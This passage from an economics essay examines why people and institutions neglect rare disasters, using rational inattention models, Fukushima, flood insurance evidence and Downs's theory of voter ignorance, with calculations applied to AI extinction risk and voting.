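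Dean and Neligh ran the closest test of the thresholds, in an experiment that varied the odds. They paid 54 students $10 for correctly judging whether 47 or 53 balls were red. Each student answered a block of 50 questions at each of four announced chances that 47 were red (50%, 60%, 75% and 85%), with the blocks in random order. Each student's answers at even odds showed how confident they needed to be before choosing 47. If the announced chance exceeded that level, the student should have answered 47 every time without looking, just as the neighbour who puts the chance of a flood at 2% should leave the report unread.

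| Announced chance of 47 red balls | Always answered 47, among those who should not have looked | Always answered 47, among those who should have looked |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 0% |
| 75% | 27% | 7% |
| 85% | 29% | 13% |

The theory predicts the right direction, but most of the students who should not have looked did not behave as it requires. The test is strict, since one stray answer in 50 counts as a failure. Still, the result gives no reason to think that people reliably stop looking at the right point, even when told the odds.

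All of these experiments used frequent events and tiny stakes. Dean and Neligh paid for only one randomly chosen question, so each correct answer in the 200-question experiment on rewards was worth at most 19 cents on average. No participant faced a rare disaster, had to guess its probability, or had only one chance to choose correctly.

### Knowing enough to look away

One objection is that a person must already know something about a danger to decide that it is not worth studying. The household needs an estimate of p before it can compare p with a threshold, and the natural way to get one is to read the report. The theory assumes that people start with this estimate, know c, B and their own λ, and are uncertain only about whether the flood is coming.

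However, with a λ of 500 and the original barrier, the household needs to know only that the chance is below 3.5%, not whether it is 2% or one in a million. It can also judge sources of information instead of the dangers themselves. Someone who stops reading the local newspaper because it has been useless for years may miss the one article about the river without ever having formed a view on floods. The newcomer who has never heard of the floods may have stopped following a source for this reason or may be ignorant purely by accident, and the theory applies only in the first case.

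People can also learn in steps, such as by reading a headline and then deciding whether to read on. Caplin and Dean's 2013 draft extends the theory to people who learn this way and can stop after any step. An observer who sees only their final choices can still apply the same two-part test. Learning in steps weakens the objection because the first step can be very small, but people still have to decide whether to take it.

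People may also misjudge how much effort attention takes them. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) gave people tasks that required attention and offered to sell them ways to make the tasks easier. People were willing to pay more when accuracy earned them more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had judged their own effort correctly. Experience and feedback did not necessarily correct the error.

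Skill may help people judge how much attention to give a problem. Howard (2024), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, examined millions of online chess moves, where time spent on one move leaves less for later ones. Strong players balanced the benefit of more thought against the lost time, while weaker players spent too long on their moves. Unskilled people can therefore give a problem too much attention as well as too little.

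The objection is strongest when a person could avert a large loss. Even allowing for the fixed effort of opening the report, the household whose barrier would save it 10,000 can justify leaving it unopened only if it already knows that the chance of a flood is below about one in six thousand. It is unlikely to know that about a river it has never studied. If it has never thought about the risk, it has no such estimate, and it would be sensible to start with a short look.

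By contrast, when preparing would reduce a household's flood loss by less than it costs (B < c), the household does not need to estimate the probability of a flood. If a resident is right that spending 100 would reduce her own loss by only 1, she can ignore the hydrology, whether the river floods every year or once in ten thousand years. But she has to be right about B, which depends on the available preparations, including self-protection such as moving her furniture upstairs.

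## Why do people and organisations prepare so little for rare disasters?

The manager of the town's waterworks may know the exact odds of a flood and still not know how to keep the pumps running in one. She has to work that out beforehand, because it will be too late once the river rises, but planning for a flood takes attention away from running the waterworks well on ordinary days. *Inattention to Rare Events* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2014; first circulated in 2011) uses Sims's theory to work out how she should divide her attention.

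### Ordinary days and the flood

In one model of rational inattention, a manager knows how likely each of two situations is but is unsure of the best action in either. She can think about both in advance, but only up to a fixed total number of bits of information. Each bit she uses on a situation cuts the expected loss from her mistakes in that situation by three quarters.

Let p(f) and p(n) be the probabilities of a flood and of normal conditions, and let U(f) and U(n) be the expected costs of her mistakes if she does no planning. If she spends x bits on the flood, her total expected loss is

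p(f) × U(f) × 4^(−x) + p(n) × U(n) × 4^(−(K − x)).

Moving a little attention to the flood lowers the first term and raises the second, each in proportion to its current size. She can therefore do better by moving attention towards whichever term is larger, and she does best when the two are equal. If L is the expected loss that remains after planning, this means that p(f) × L(f) = p(n) × L(n), or

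L(f) ÷ L(n) = p(n) ÷ p(f).

If a flood is one thousandth as likely as normal conditions, a rationally inattentive person's mistakes in a flood will do a thousand times as much damage as her mistakes in normal conditions. Good performance on ordinary days is therefore no evidence that someone will perform well in an emergency.

This result holds only if she gives some thought to both situations. She gives the flood none if

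p(f) × U(f) ≤ p(n) × U(n) × 4^(−K).

The left side is the weighted loss from a flood she hasn't planned for at all, and the right side is the weighted loss that remains in normal conditions after she has spent all her attention on them. Suppose she has three bits of attention, normal conditions are a thousand times as likely as a flood, and her mistakes in normal conditions would cause a loss of 100 without planning. Three bits reduce that loss to about 1.6, so she ignores any flood in which her mistakes without planning would cause a loss of less than about 1,560.

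| Cost of mistakes in an unplanned flood | Bits spent on the flood | Cost left in normal conditions | Cost left in a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.6 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.67 | 4.0 | 4,000 |
| 100,000 | 1.5 | 12.5 | 12,500 |
| 10,000,000 | 3 | 100 | 156,250 |

In the last row, the manager thinks only about the flood. According to the model, then, even an unlikely disaster should take up all of people's attention if it is terrible enough and thinking about it would reduce the damage.

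Dean and Neligh's results are evidence against the assumption that total attention is fixed, but the main result does not depend on that assumption. If each bit had a constant cost instead, the manager would plan for each situation until the value of one more bit equalled its cost, and the weighted losses would again be equal.

### The empty page at Fukushima

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt apply the model to the Fukushima nuclear accident. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's outside power supply, and the tsunami that followed knocked out all but one of its emergency diesel generators. With the cooling system disabled, pressure rose inside the reactors, and the staff decided to vent the first of them. They found no instructions in the emergency manual for venting a reactor without electricity, so they improvised through the night. At about half past two the next afternoon they confirmed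 that the pressure was falling. Shortly afterwards, a hydrogen explosion destroyed the reactor building.

The operator, Tepco, had no plan at all for this situation, rather than one it had considered and rejected as too expensive. This corresponds to the first row of the table. Its routine work didn't help much either. In the model, thinking about ordinary days also improves emergency decisions if the best actions in the two situations are correlated, but the benefit grows slowly as the correlation rises. With a correlation of 0.5, someone who knew exactly what to do on ordinary days would have removed only a quarter of their uncertainty about the emergency.

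There was evidence that such a disaster could happen. An earthquake in the year 869 had sent a wave more than two miles inland in the same region, and a member of a safety commission could have learned this in June 2009, when the subject came up at a meeting that several Tepco officials attended. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt make a similar point about the investment bank Lehman Brothers. In the 13 months before it collapsed in September 2008, the price of insurance against its default implied an average probability of about 3% that it would default within a year. Yet American officials and bankers spent almost all of their last weekend of meetings planning a sale of the bank, and very little time on what to do if nobody would buy it.

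These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because Maćkowiak and Wiederholt chose them after the fact, knowing that the preparations had failed. The missing instructions also don't show whether managers judged the event too unlikely to plan for or disliked admitting that it could happen. The model explains missing instructions better than it would explain a sea wall that was too low, since writing instructions takes little except thought.

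### Losses that fall on others

Tepco's managers also stood to lose much less than the people living around the plant. Limited liability, which caps what a person or company can lose, reduces preparation for rare events more than for ordinary ones. When the manager of the waterworks makes a small mistake on an ordinary day, the company pays the full cost. Her mistakes in a flood are large, so the losses are much more likely to exceed the cap, which weakens the incentive to avoid them.

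Suppose a flood the company hadn't planned for would cost 10,000, but bankruptcy would cap the company's loss at 1,000 and leave the rest of the damage to the town. Without the cap, the manager would spend 0.67 bits on the flood. With it, the company has at most 1,000 at stake, which is below the threshold of 1,560, so she gives the flood no thought. This cap is extreme. The general proof assumes a milder one, at least three times the loss expected in the rare event if there were no cap.

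The wish to do what others do has a similar effect. If other people haven't thought about a flood, what they do in one will hardly depend on the circumstances, so someone who wants to match them gains little from working out the right response. The wish to match others discourages thought about any situation, but most of all about those that others already neglect. Suppose the manager is equally unsure what to do in a flood and on an ordinary day. If she cares only about taking the right action, she ignores the flood unless a mistake of a given size does about 16 times as much harm in a flood as on an ordinary day. If she cares equally about matching other managers and taking the right action, the figure rises to about 61.

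In the 2011 version of *Inattention to Rare Events*, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt suggest that imitation mattered at Tepco because companies are punished less for failing when others fail too. They add that at 14 of 15 leading American and European banks, the chief executive in 2010 had already held that post or another senior one at the bank before Lehman collapsed. By the 2014 version, they thought imitation had mattered less than limited liability in these cases.

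Low preparation can still be the best use of limited attention from society's point of view. Planning for a flood takes attention away from ordinary days, and if the manager bears all the losses and does not care what others do, a benevolent planner with the same limits would divide attention exactly as she does. If limited liability caps the manager's losses, the planner also counts the damage above the cap, and so would want her to think more about the flood, even at the expense of ordinary days. The published version, *Lack of preparation for rare events* (2018), keeps this conclusion.

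When managers want to match each other's plans, whether requiring them to prepare more would help depends on the payoffs. If one manager thinks harder about floods, the average response suits the circumstances better, which can help everyone, but that response also becomes harder for the others to predict and match. The two effects can cancel out, and the 2011 version concludes that in that case a law requiring nuclear operators to plan for a tsunami would bring no benefit. However, its measure of welfare includes only the people who make the plans. It leaves out the families living near the plant, who would have a good case for the law.

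### A quiet record

So far the manager has known the odds. In an extension of the model, people estimate the probability of a rare event from how often it has happened. They start with what statisticians call a Beta(1, 99) distribution, which is equivalent to having seen one event in 100 periods. Their estimate is then

(1 + number of events) ÷ (100 + number of periods).

The estimated probability begins at 1%, which is also the true probability in this example. After 100 quiet periods it has fallen to 1/200, or 0.5%. If the event happens in the next period, the estimate rises to 2/201, or almost exactly 1%. The people in the example are reasoning correctly and have not been especially lucky, since a 1% event fails to occur in 100 periods about 37% of the time. But they are least prepared just before the event. In the manager's case, halving the estimated probability would raise the expected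 cost of her mistakes in a flood by about 40%, as long as she still gave the possibility of a flood some thought.

This way of learning works better for river floods than for a new technology. The formula assumes the probability of a catastrophe is the same in every period, so each year without one is evidence about the next. If a system can cause a catastrophe only once it passes some level of ability, the years before then would be quiet however dangerous later systems turn out to be, so they should not lower anyone's estimate of the risk. Accidents and near misses with weaker systems may be informative, but the formula leaves them out because it counts only catastrophes.

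With a short record, the estimate also depends almost entirely on a person's starting belief. After four quiet years, someone who began with Beta(1, 99) puts the yearly probability at just under 1%, while someone who began with Beta(1, 1), which treats every probability as equally likely, puts it at 17%. People can revise their estimates after a flood, but nobody would be left to do so after human extinction. A quiet record may therefore explain why some people feel safe from AI, but it is weak evidence that they are safe.

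### What it costs to prepare for something unlikely

Sundaresan (2022), in *Emergency Preparation and Uncertainty Persistence*, reaches a similar conclusion about neglect with a different model. An investor expects the market to rise or fall tomorrow and can study in advance what would follow in each case. Studying either case has the same cost, but it helps only if that case occurs. She therefore prepares more for the more likely case. She ignores the other if the first small step of preparation would cost more than its discounted benefit multiplied by the probability of that case.

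Suppose the first hour that the manager of the waterworks spends planning for a flood costs 20 and would save 2,000 if the flood came. She should spend the hour if the chance of a flood is above 1%. At 0.5%, the hour would save only 10 on average, so she should ignore the risk.

Under the standard entropy cost, by contrast, the cost of attending to an event falls in proportion to its probability. At 0.5%, the hour would cost an average of only 0.1, and the manager should still spend it. The benefit is also proportional to the probability, so the probability does not affect her decision, and she should be equally well prepared for every event, however rare.

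The right assumption depends on when the thinking takes place. Someone who can look up the instructions after a flood begins spends time reading them only in years with a flood, so the average time spent is proportional to the probability of a flood. But someone has to write the manual beforehand, which takes just as long whether or not a flood comes. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt also use entropy, but they apply it to planning done in advance, so in their model a bit of information about the flood takes as much attention as a bit about ordinary days.

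Sundaresan cites a 1977 experiment by the psychologists Shaw and Shaw that conflicts with the entropy measure. They told people how likely a visual stimulus was to appear in different parts of their field of view. People identified stimuli accurately in likely places but not in unlikely ones. This supports an information cost that does not fall with probability, though identifying a stimulus on a screen is very different from making an emergency plan.

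The conclusion also holds under some changes to the model. If preparing for rare events is harder than preparing for common ones, people neglect them even more. The result could reverse only if preparing for rare events were easier. The effect weakens if the investor can gather more information later, but only slightly unless that information is easy to get. After a surprise, she finds it harder to prepare because many outcomes now seem possible. She spends more on preparation in total but is less well prepared for each outcome.

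Sundaresan's probabilities are "risk-weighted", so a terrible outcome counts as if it were more likely. He assumes that at some point the low probability outweighs the harm, and his example is that most people do not prepare for a meteor hitting their home. That is plausible for one house, but the model does not establish where that point lies for a danger to everyone.

### Flood insurance and flood scores

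Household preparation for disasters provides a better test than Fukushima, because researchers can observe many households facing similar risks. Households often prepare little. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* cites an official estimate that only 17% of the residents most affected by Hurricane Harvey, which struck Texas in 2017, had flood insurance.

Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, explain such figures by the effort it takes to find out how likely a loss is. Suppose this effort is worth 30, and a household would gain 600 from insurance if its risk turned out to be high. Finding out is then worthwhile only if the household thinks there is more than a 5% chance that its risk is high. If it thinks the chance is lower, it sensibly stays uninsured, even if the insurance is a bargain.

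In a 2001 draft, *Ignoring Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly also raise a difficulty for the idea that people neglect rare disasters because researching the risk takes effort. An insurance premium reflects the risk, so someone who trusts competition to keep insurers' profits low could buy a policy without any research. This effort therefore explains neglect best among people who also expect to be overcharged. Kunreuther and Pauly believe that many do, and add that people show little interest in probabilities anyway. In one experiment on risky business decisions, only 22% of participants asked for them.

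The main proposal is to combine several risks in one insurance policy. Suppose learning about each of five dangers takes 30 units of effort and brings a benefit worth 12 of those units. A household will ignore all five. If one policy covers them all and takes a single search, the household can gain a benefit worth 60 units for 30 units of effort.

The effort of searching for insurance cannot fully explain why people go without it, however. *Household Take-up of Subsidized Insurance* (Collier, Huber and colleagues, 2022) studied American households whose heavily subsidised flood insurance became more expensive. About a quarter cancelled, although the policies still cost less than a fair rate. These households had little left to search for, because they already had insurance. The cancellations also closely followed periods of negative media coverage.

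Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, examined how floods affect demand for insurance. He used records of American flood policies from 1990 to 2007 and data on large floods, which hit 92% of the counties in his sample at least once. He compared changes in insurance in communities that had just been flooded with changes in communities in the same state that had not. The federal government sets the premiums and does not raise them for homeowners whose houses have flooded, so price changes do not explain the results.

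Insurance take-up showed no trend before a flood. It rose by 8% in the year of the flood and was 9% above its earlier level a year later. The increase then faded, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from zero.

This resembles the rise and fall in the Beta example, but people who learned correctly would have reacted differently. Decades of flood records already existed, so one more flood should have changed their estimates less, and the change should have faded more slowly. Gallagher found that a model in which people give less weight to older floods fits better. People may forget those floods, or may have moved in since and find the history too much trouble to look up, which would be consistent with rational inattention.

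His evidence from television is harder to reconcile with it. In communities that had not flooded but shared a local television market with one that had, insurance rose about a third as much as in the flooded community. The response was no larger where the communities had similar flood histories, even though the news was more relevant there. This looks more like an effect of salience, meaning how readily a danger comes to mind, than a careful choice of what to learn.

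The largest experiment removed most of the effort of finding out about a home's flood risk. In late 2020, the American property website Redfin randomly divided 17.5 million users into two groups. One group saw a flood score from 1 to 10 on the page of every home they viewed, together with the chance of a flood over 30 years. The other group saw the same pages without this information (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024, *Expecting Climate Change*).

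Among users who had been looking at homes with a high flood risk, after two months those who saw the scores were viewing homes with 12% less risk. They made offers on homes with scores about 57% lower than those the other group chose. The scores had little effect on the searches of people who were already looking at safer homes. A high-risk home also sold for about $7,000 (1.7%) less if everyone who viewed it on Redfin saw its score than if nobody did.

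Many of these buyers had evidently neglected the risk because they did not know about it, since a single number was enough to change their behaviour. Few wanted much more detail, as Redfin reported that users clicked on the flood section for further information only 2.8% of the time.

*Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take-up Decisions?* (Cai and Song, 2015) found that telling farmers the probability of a disaster strongly increased their purchases of weather insurance. Playing a game that simulated disasters raised purchases by 46%, but when farmers received both, the probability had the greater effect.

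House hunters have unusually good reason to use information about flood risk, because they are about to make a large decision and can easily choose another house. Existing owners may react differently. Fairweather and colleagues cite a survey experiment by Conell-Price and Mulder (2024) in which homeowners who had underestimated their flood risk did not revise their beliefs when they learned the true figure. The information was still of some use to them, since owners can buy insurance, but Fairweather and colleagues suspect they resisted it because it was bad news about their most valuable possession.

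### Is an AI catastrophe rare?

Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. That is a view about policy and does not show how likely they think a catastrophe is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), also from November, still uses a 2023 survey as its human benchmark for the probability.

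The 2023 survey asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question. The median answer was 5%, but some much higher answers raised the mean to 16.2%. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, notes in its *FAQ* that it asked about such outcomes in four ways, and that the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. These figures are three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

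Whether a 5% risk of an AI catastrophe is rare depends on the period, and the question gave no time limit. Spread evenly over a century, the risk would be about one in 2,000 a year, and over 25 years about one in 500. A house on the edge of an American "100-year" flood plain has a one in 100 chance of flooding each year, and many owners of such houses are uninsured. Someone who plans one year at a time could therefore regard an AI catastrophe as rarer than a flood, while someone planning for their children's lifetimes would not consider it rare.

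Rarity alone would not justify ignoring a disaster, whether its probability was 5% or one in 2,000. At 5%, the manager of the waterworks would give it no thought only if the loss from mistakes she made without planning was below about 30, less than a third of the loss from such mistakes on an ordinary day. At one in 2,000, the limit rises to about 3,000, or 30 times the ordinary loss. Almost anyone who counted the full loss from human extinction would put it above both limits.

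Current forecasts suggest that a smaller AI disaster is more likely than not. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of experts from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If they are right, the first AI disaster of this kind will probably fall far short of extinction. Gallagher's findings on homeowners suggest that public attention would then rise sharply, including in places where the event had little relevance, and fade within a decade.

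The model can still explain why someone who accepts the 5% makes no plans. A person's own losses are capped, since they can't lose more through extinction than their life and everything they care about, and those who care mainly about themselves may see little difference between extinction and a fatal car crash. More importantly, U(f) measures how much a person loses through their own mistakes, not the size of the disaster, so it is zero for anyone who can neither reduce the danger nor protect themselves from it.

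## Why would a voter who fears a catastrophe not study it?

People who cannot protect themselves from a catastrophe can usually still vote. An American who fears a catastrophe from AI could spend a few evenings finding out which candidate would do more to prevent one. In 1957, the economist Anthony Downs explained why a sensible person might not bother, even with a disaster at stake. The neglect he describes is a failure to learn, so even a very worried person can neglect a risk.

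### Why the voter saves the effort

*An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs, 1957) starts with a voter who wants the government that would benefit him most. He should keep collecting information as long as the improvement in his decision is worth more than what he gives up to get the next piece. Most of what he gives up is time, which already includes the attention he would spend in Sims's theory.

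Unless his vote decides the election, a voter who picks the wrong party out of ignorance is no worse off for the mistake, because the same party would have won anyway. Downs concludes that the benefit of voting correctly is usually so small that even a trivial effort to learn would outweigh it. He adds that this holds however much the voter would lose if the wrong party won.

The benefits of an informed electorate are also shared. When most voters know which policies serve them, the government has to follow those policies, and voters who never studied gain as much as anyone. When most voters are ignorant, one person cannot change that by studying. Each voter therefore avoids the effort of studying, and they all get a worse government than they could have had.

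The town that needed a flood barrier faced the same problem, but it could tax every household to pay for it. Downs doubts that a government could force people to be informed, because it would struggle to measure what they know, nobody agrees on how much they should know, and interfering in their lives might do more harm than good. The closest democracies have come is requiring children to take civics lessons.

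Downs expects voters to get some "free" information without extra effort, by talking to friends, reading the newspaper at the barber's and listening to the radio on the way to work. A person could easily come to fear AI in this way and look no further. Downs also gives four reasons why a rational person might learn more: they enjoy it, they expect a very close election, they want to sway other people's votes, or they want to lobby the government. People who want to sway others pass on only the facts that favour their side, so free information may be badly slanted even if all of it is true.

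### The value of study to one person

The value of studying the candidates is the gain if the better one wins, multiplied by the chance that one vote decides the election (the pivotal probability) and by the chance that studying leads the voter to switch from the worse candidate to the better one.

Suppose the better candidate would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. If a voter values her own life at $10 million, that difference is worth $100,000 to her. For the pivotal probability, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used state-by-state forecasts from the week before the 2008 presidential election, and estimated that the average American voter had a chance of 1 in 60 million. Finally, suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that study would move her from the worse candidate to the better one. Study is then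 worth

$10,000,000 × 0.01 × (1 ÷ 60,000,000) × 0.1 ≈ $0.0002,

or about two hundredths of a cent.

If proper study took effort worth $200, she would need a personal stake of $120 billion to justify it. Greater fear makes little difference. Even if the worse candidate made extinction certain and the better one ruled it out, study would be worth less than two cents to her. If she lived in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado, where Gelman and colleagues put the chance of casting the decisive vote at about 1 in 10 million, the original figure would rise only to a tenth of a cent. If she had a husband and three children whom she valued as highly as herself, study would still be worth only $0.0008.

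Strictly, switching a vote changes the margin by two votes, which roughly doubles the value of study in all these examples but leaves the conclusion the same.

### Counting everyone else

Downs's voter cares only about himself. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, keep his reasoning but let voters care about other people. They write the benefit of electing the better candidate as

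B = B(self) + α × N × B(soc).

N is the number of people the election affects, B(soc) is the average benefit to each of them, and α is the weight the voter gives to a stranger's benefit relative to her own. The pivotal probability is K/n, where n is the number of voters and K is about 10 in a close election and smaller in others. The expected benefit to other people, as the voter weighs it, is therefore

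α × K × (N/n) × B(soc).

In a larger country a vote is less likely to be decisive, but a decisive vote affects more people, and the two effects cancel out. Suppose each of two candidates is expected to get between 47% and 53% of the vote, a third of the population votes, and electing the better candidate would be worth $10 to each citizen. Edlin and colleagues calculate that one vote is worth $250 to the rest of the country. A voter who values benefits to others at a tenth of benefits to herself should be willing to take up to $25 worth of trouble to cast it. Edlin and colleagues apply the same logic to gathering information before voting.

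Extinction raises the stakes further because it would also kill people who have no vote in the election. The ratio of people affected to voters, N/n, is about 3 for an ordinary national issue, but about 60 for a danger to all 8 billion people, since roughly 130 million Americans voted in 2008.

The voter described earlier might prefer the wrong candidate. Electing the worse candidate would cause 80 million deaths on average, which is 1% of 8 billion. One vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, so a wrong vote would cause 1.3 deaths on average. If study has a 1 in 10 chance of correcting the vote, it would save 0.13 lives on average, which is worth about $133,000 at $1 million a life.

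| Pivotal probability | Worth of study to a selfish voter | Worth of study to everyone | Weight on strangers at which $200 of effort pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $0.001 | $800,000 | 0.00025 |
| 1 in 60 million | $0.0002 | $133,000 | 0.0015 |
| 1 in 1 billion | $0.00001 | $8,000 | 0.025 |

The exact chance that one vote decides the election matters a great deal to an altruistic voter but hardly at all to a selfish one, for whom study is worthless at any plausible figure. Scholars disagree about how to estimate that chance. In *On the probability of being decisive* (2012), the philosopher Jason Brennan contrasts Gelman's statistical estimates, which draw on election data, with the formula Brennan himself had used, which starts from assumptions about voters.

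Formulas of this type can give absurdly low answers. If each of 100 million voters independently had exactly a 51% chance of voting for the favourite, a tie would be 200 standard deviations from the expected result and would almost certainly never happen. But nobody can know before an election that the chance is exactly 51%. Edlin and colleagues reject a published figure of 10⁻⁹⁰ because over 500 congressional elections in the past century were each decided by fewer than 1,000 votes.

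The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), sets a lower limit on the chance of a tie, assuming only that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. A tie is then at least as likely as the average result in which the underdog wins. With 130 million voters there are about 65 million such results, so if the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, the chance of a tie is at least 1 in 650 million. The limit applies to elections without an electoral college. Even a chance of 1 in 650 million would make study worth over $12,000 to an altruist in the example.

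### Does the altruist have to study?

Someone who gave strangers a weight of 0.0015, which is very low, would still pay up to $1,500 to save a stranger's life. Many people never spend money in this way, perhaps because they care less than that or doubt that the money would help. Voters may also care more about some strangers than others. If the voter counted only the 340 million or so people in the United States, study would be worth about $5,700 at full weight, and she would need to give them a weight of at least 0.035 for it to be worth the cost.

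Uncertainty about which policy would help is a better reason not to study. The 1 in 10 chance of correcting a vote leaves out the chance of spoiling one. If two evenings of reading are as likely to move people to the worse candidate as to the better one, the reading is worthless no matter how many lives are at stake. This could easily happen with AI, where a law that slows one company might hand the lead to a less careful one. Gibbons, in *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, cites an argument by Brennan and Christopher Freiman that the altruistic case for voting applies only to a small group who are unusually well placed to judge. On this view, learning enough to join that group would take most people too much effort.

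However, studying can be worthwhile even if the net chance that it corrects the vote is small. That chance must be at least 1.5% for a voter who values a stranger's welfare at 1% of their own, but only about 1 in 6,700 for a perfect altruist.

Study is also pointless if the candidates would handle the danger equally well or badly. Downs makes this point about similar parties. If the candidates differed by a thousandth of a percentage point instead of a whole one, study would be worth only $133 even to a voter who valued strangers as highly as herself, less than the $200 of effort it takes. So the many Americans who trust neither party on AI might reasonably not read the candidates' AI policies.

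But a voter can hardly know that the candidates are alike, or that the policies are beyond her, without looking into them a little. Suppose ten minutes with a voter guide takes effort worth $5 and has a 1 in 100 chance of correcting her vote. Reading it would be worth the effort if she put a weight of at least about 0.0004 on other people's welfare. Altruism therefore gives most people who fear a catastrophe a good reason to read briefly about the choice, but a weaker reason to study it at length.

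The same arithmetic explains why someone might vote without studying. In Edlin and colleagues' example with ordinary stakes, the vote was worth $25 to a person with an α of 0.1. Studying that has a 1 in 10 chance of correcting that vote is worth only $2.50, so this person should vote but not spend an evening reading manifestos. *Voting as a Rational Choice* offers some evidence that people think of others when they take part in politics. In a 2001 British survey, 66% of respondents saw political activity as a good way to get benefits for groups they cared about, such as pensioners, while only 25% saw it as a good way to get them for themselves and their families.

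A conscientious electorate doesn't need everyone to study. *Ethical Voters and Costly Information Acquisition* (Feddersen and Sandroni, 2006) models voters who want to do their part for the common good. A significant fraction of them make the effort to become informed, but some stay uninformed even when it would take almost no effort.

### Do voters think about the odds?

Gibbons sets out the case of critics who object that Downs's calculation cannot explain voters' ignorance if voters never make the calculation. They argue that most people have probably never considered their chance of deciding an election, and that those who don't register to vote rarely say it is because one vote makes no difference. The critics call this ignorance "radical" because people don't know what information they are missing and never chose to go without it.

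Laboratory elections also suggest that people do not respond to the chance of casting the deciding vote as the theory requires. In the experiments in *What Makes Voters Turn Out* (2018), voting had a cost and participants saw polls of the others' preferences. Participants were more likely to vote when they predicted a bigger lead for their own side, whereas someone who votes only to be decisive should stay at home if her side is far ahead.

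Gibbons replies that ignorance can be both radical and rational, because people can respond to incentives without being aware of it. Someone who has followed politics for years without seeing it affect her life may start reading the sports pages instead, without ever deciding to. Like the "as-if" defence of rational inattention, this reply fits almost any ignorant voter, so a useful test has to change people's reasons to learn and measure whether they learn more.

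### Paying people to vote

Researchers have mostly done this by giving people a reason to vote. If people learn in order to vote well, those who expect to vote should learn more. But a strict reading of Downs predicts almost no change, because a reward for voting doesn't make a person's vote more likely to decide the election. An increase in learning would show that people care about choosing well even when their choice doesn't affect the result.

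The clearest increase was in San Francisco's November 2011 city election. Shineman (2012), in *Incentivizing participation would increase voter turnout and political information*, surveyed 349 people before and after the election. She gave half of them a voter registration card, a packet on how to vote, two email reminders and a $25 payment card, which she would cancel if they did not vote. Turnout rose from 45% to over 80%, according to official records.

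Shineman (2016), in *If You Mobilize Them, They Will Become Informed*, concludes that encouraging people to vote also encourages them to inform themselves. The people she encouraged to vote also learned more, although she did not pay them to learn. They placed the candidates more accurately on the political spectrum, were more likely to have watched the debates, and had opinions on more of the eight ballot measures. They also knew more about the city's unusual voting system, but some of that gain may have come directly from the packet, which explained how to fill in the ballot. Their interest in politics beyond the campaign did not change.

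Peru fines people who do not vote, and the results there were different. The government had reduced the fine, but many people did not know this. Before the 2010 municipal elections, León (2013), in *Turnout, Political Preferences and Information*, told some voters the new amounts and reminded others only that a fine existed. After the election he checked people's identity cards, which carry proof of voting. In the published version of the paper, learning of a 50% cut reduced turnout by 2.6 percentage points, and learning of a 75% cut by 5.3. Learning of either cut had no effect on whether people sought political information.

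This is a weaker test than Shineman's because so few people changed their behaviour. Around 94% of León's sample voted, and most of them kept the same plans even after the larger cut. If everyone who stopped voting had also learned a fifth less, average learning would have fallen by only about 1%, which a survey could easily miss.

*How Effective Are Monetary Incentives to Vote?*, a later study of Peru by Leon Ciliotta, Martinez and Gonzales, offers stronger evidence that a fine does little to make people choose carefully. Almost 90% of the extra votes produced by a slightly larger fine were blank or invalid.

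Voting in Brazil becomes compulsory at 18. Lopez de Leon and Rizzi (2014), in *A Test for the Rational Ignorance Hypothesis*, used this age limit to compare young people who had to vote with others who could choose. They found no effect of voting on what the young people knew about politics or on how much political information they consumed. The survey covered four high schools in and around São Paulo. Students on either side of the age limit would have heard much the same news and talked to the same friends, so small differences might not have shown up.

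Other evidence is also mixed. In a working paper on compulsory voting, Bruce and Costa Lima describe a laboratory election by Grosser and colleagues in which participants were more likely to pay for information when they could not abstain. They also cite two studies, one by Loewen and colleagues and one by Birch, that found no link between compulsory voting and being informed. *Are Voters Rationally Ignorant?* finds only partial support for Downs in data from the 1997 Portuguese local elections.

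These results may mean that the type of pressure matters. Shineman's participants received help and reminders as well as money. They also had a lot to find out, because the election had many candidates and no party labels on the ballot. People who vote to avoid a fine can leave the ballot blank. Compulsory voting alone is unlikely to lead voters to learn much about AI.

Making information easier to use may work better. In the local-election experiments in *Civic Option*, most people who were offered political information accepted it, including many with little interest in politics. Voter guides and party labels also helped people find candidates who shared their views. These results are consistent with people caring a little about voting well but disliking the effort of finding out how.

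### When slightly informed voters choose well

An electorate may choose well even if every voter knows almost nothing, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. If each of a million voters has a 50.1% chance of picking the better candidate, that candidate wins about 98% of the time. If each voter's chance falls to 50.01%, the better candidate wins only 58% of the time with a million voters, but 98% of the time with 100 million.

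Martinelli (2003), in *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?*, asks whether voters would learn even this much. In his model, each voter chooses an amount x to learn, at a cost C(x), and then picks the better option with probability 1/2 + x. As the electorate grows, each vote matters less and x shrinks towards zero, as Downs predicted. Whether the majority still chooses well depends on how quickly x shrinks, which depends on the cost of learning the first small amount.

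If even the first step of learning takes noticeable effort, everyone in a large enough electorate stops learning, and the election result is no better than a coin toss. People still learn a tiny amount if that step takes almost no effort. Martinelli illustrates this with the cost function C(x) = x^γ, in which a higher γ means the first steps take less effort.

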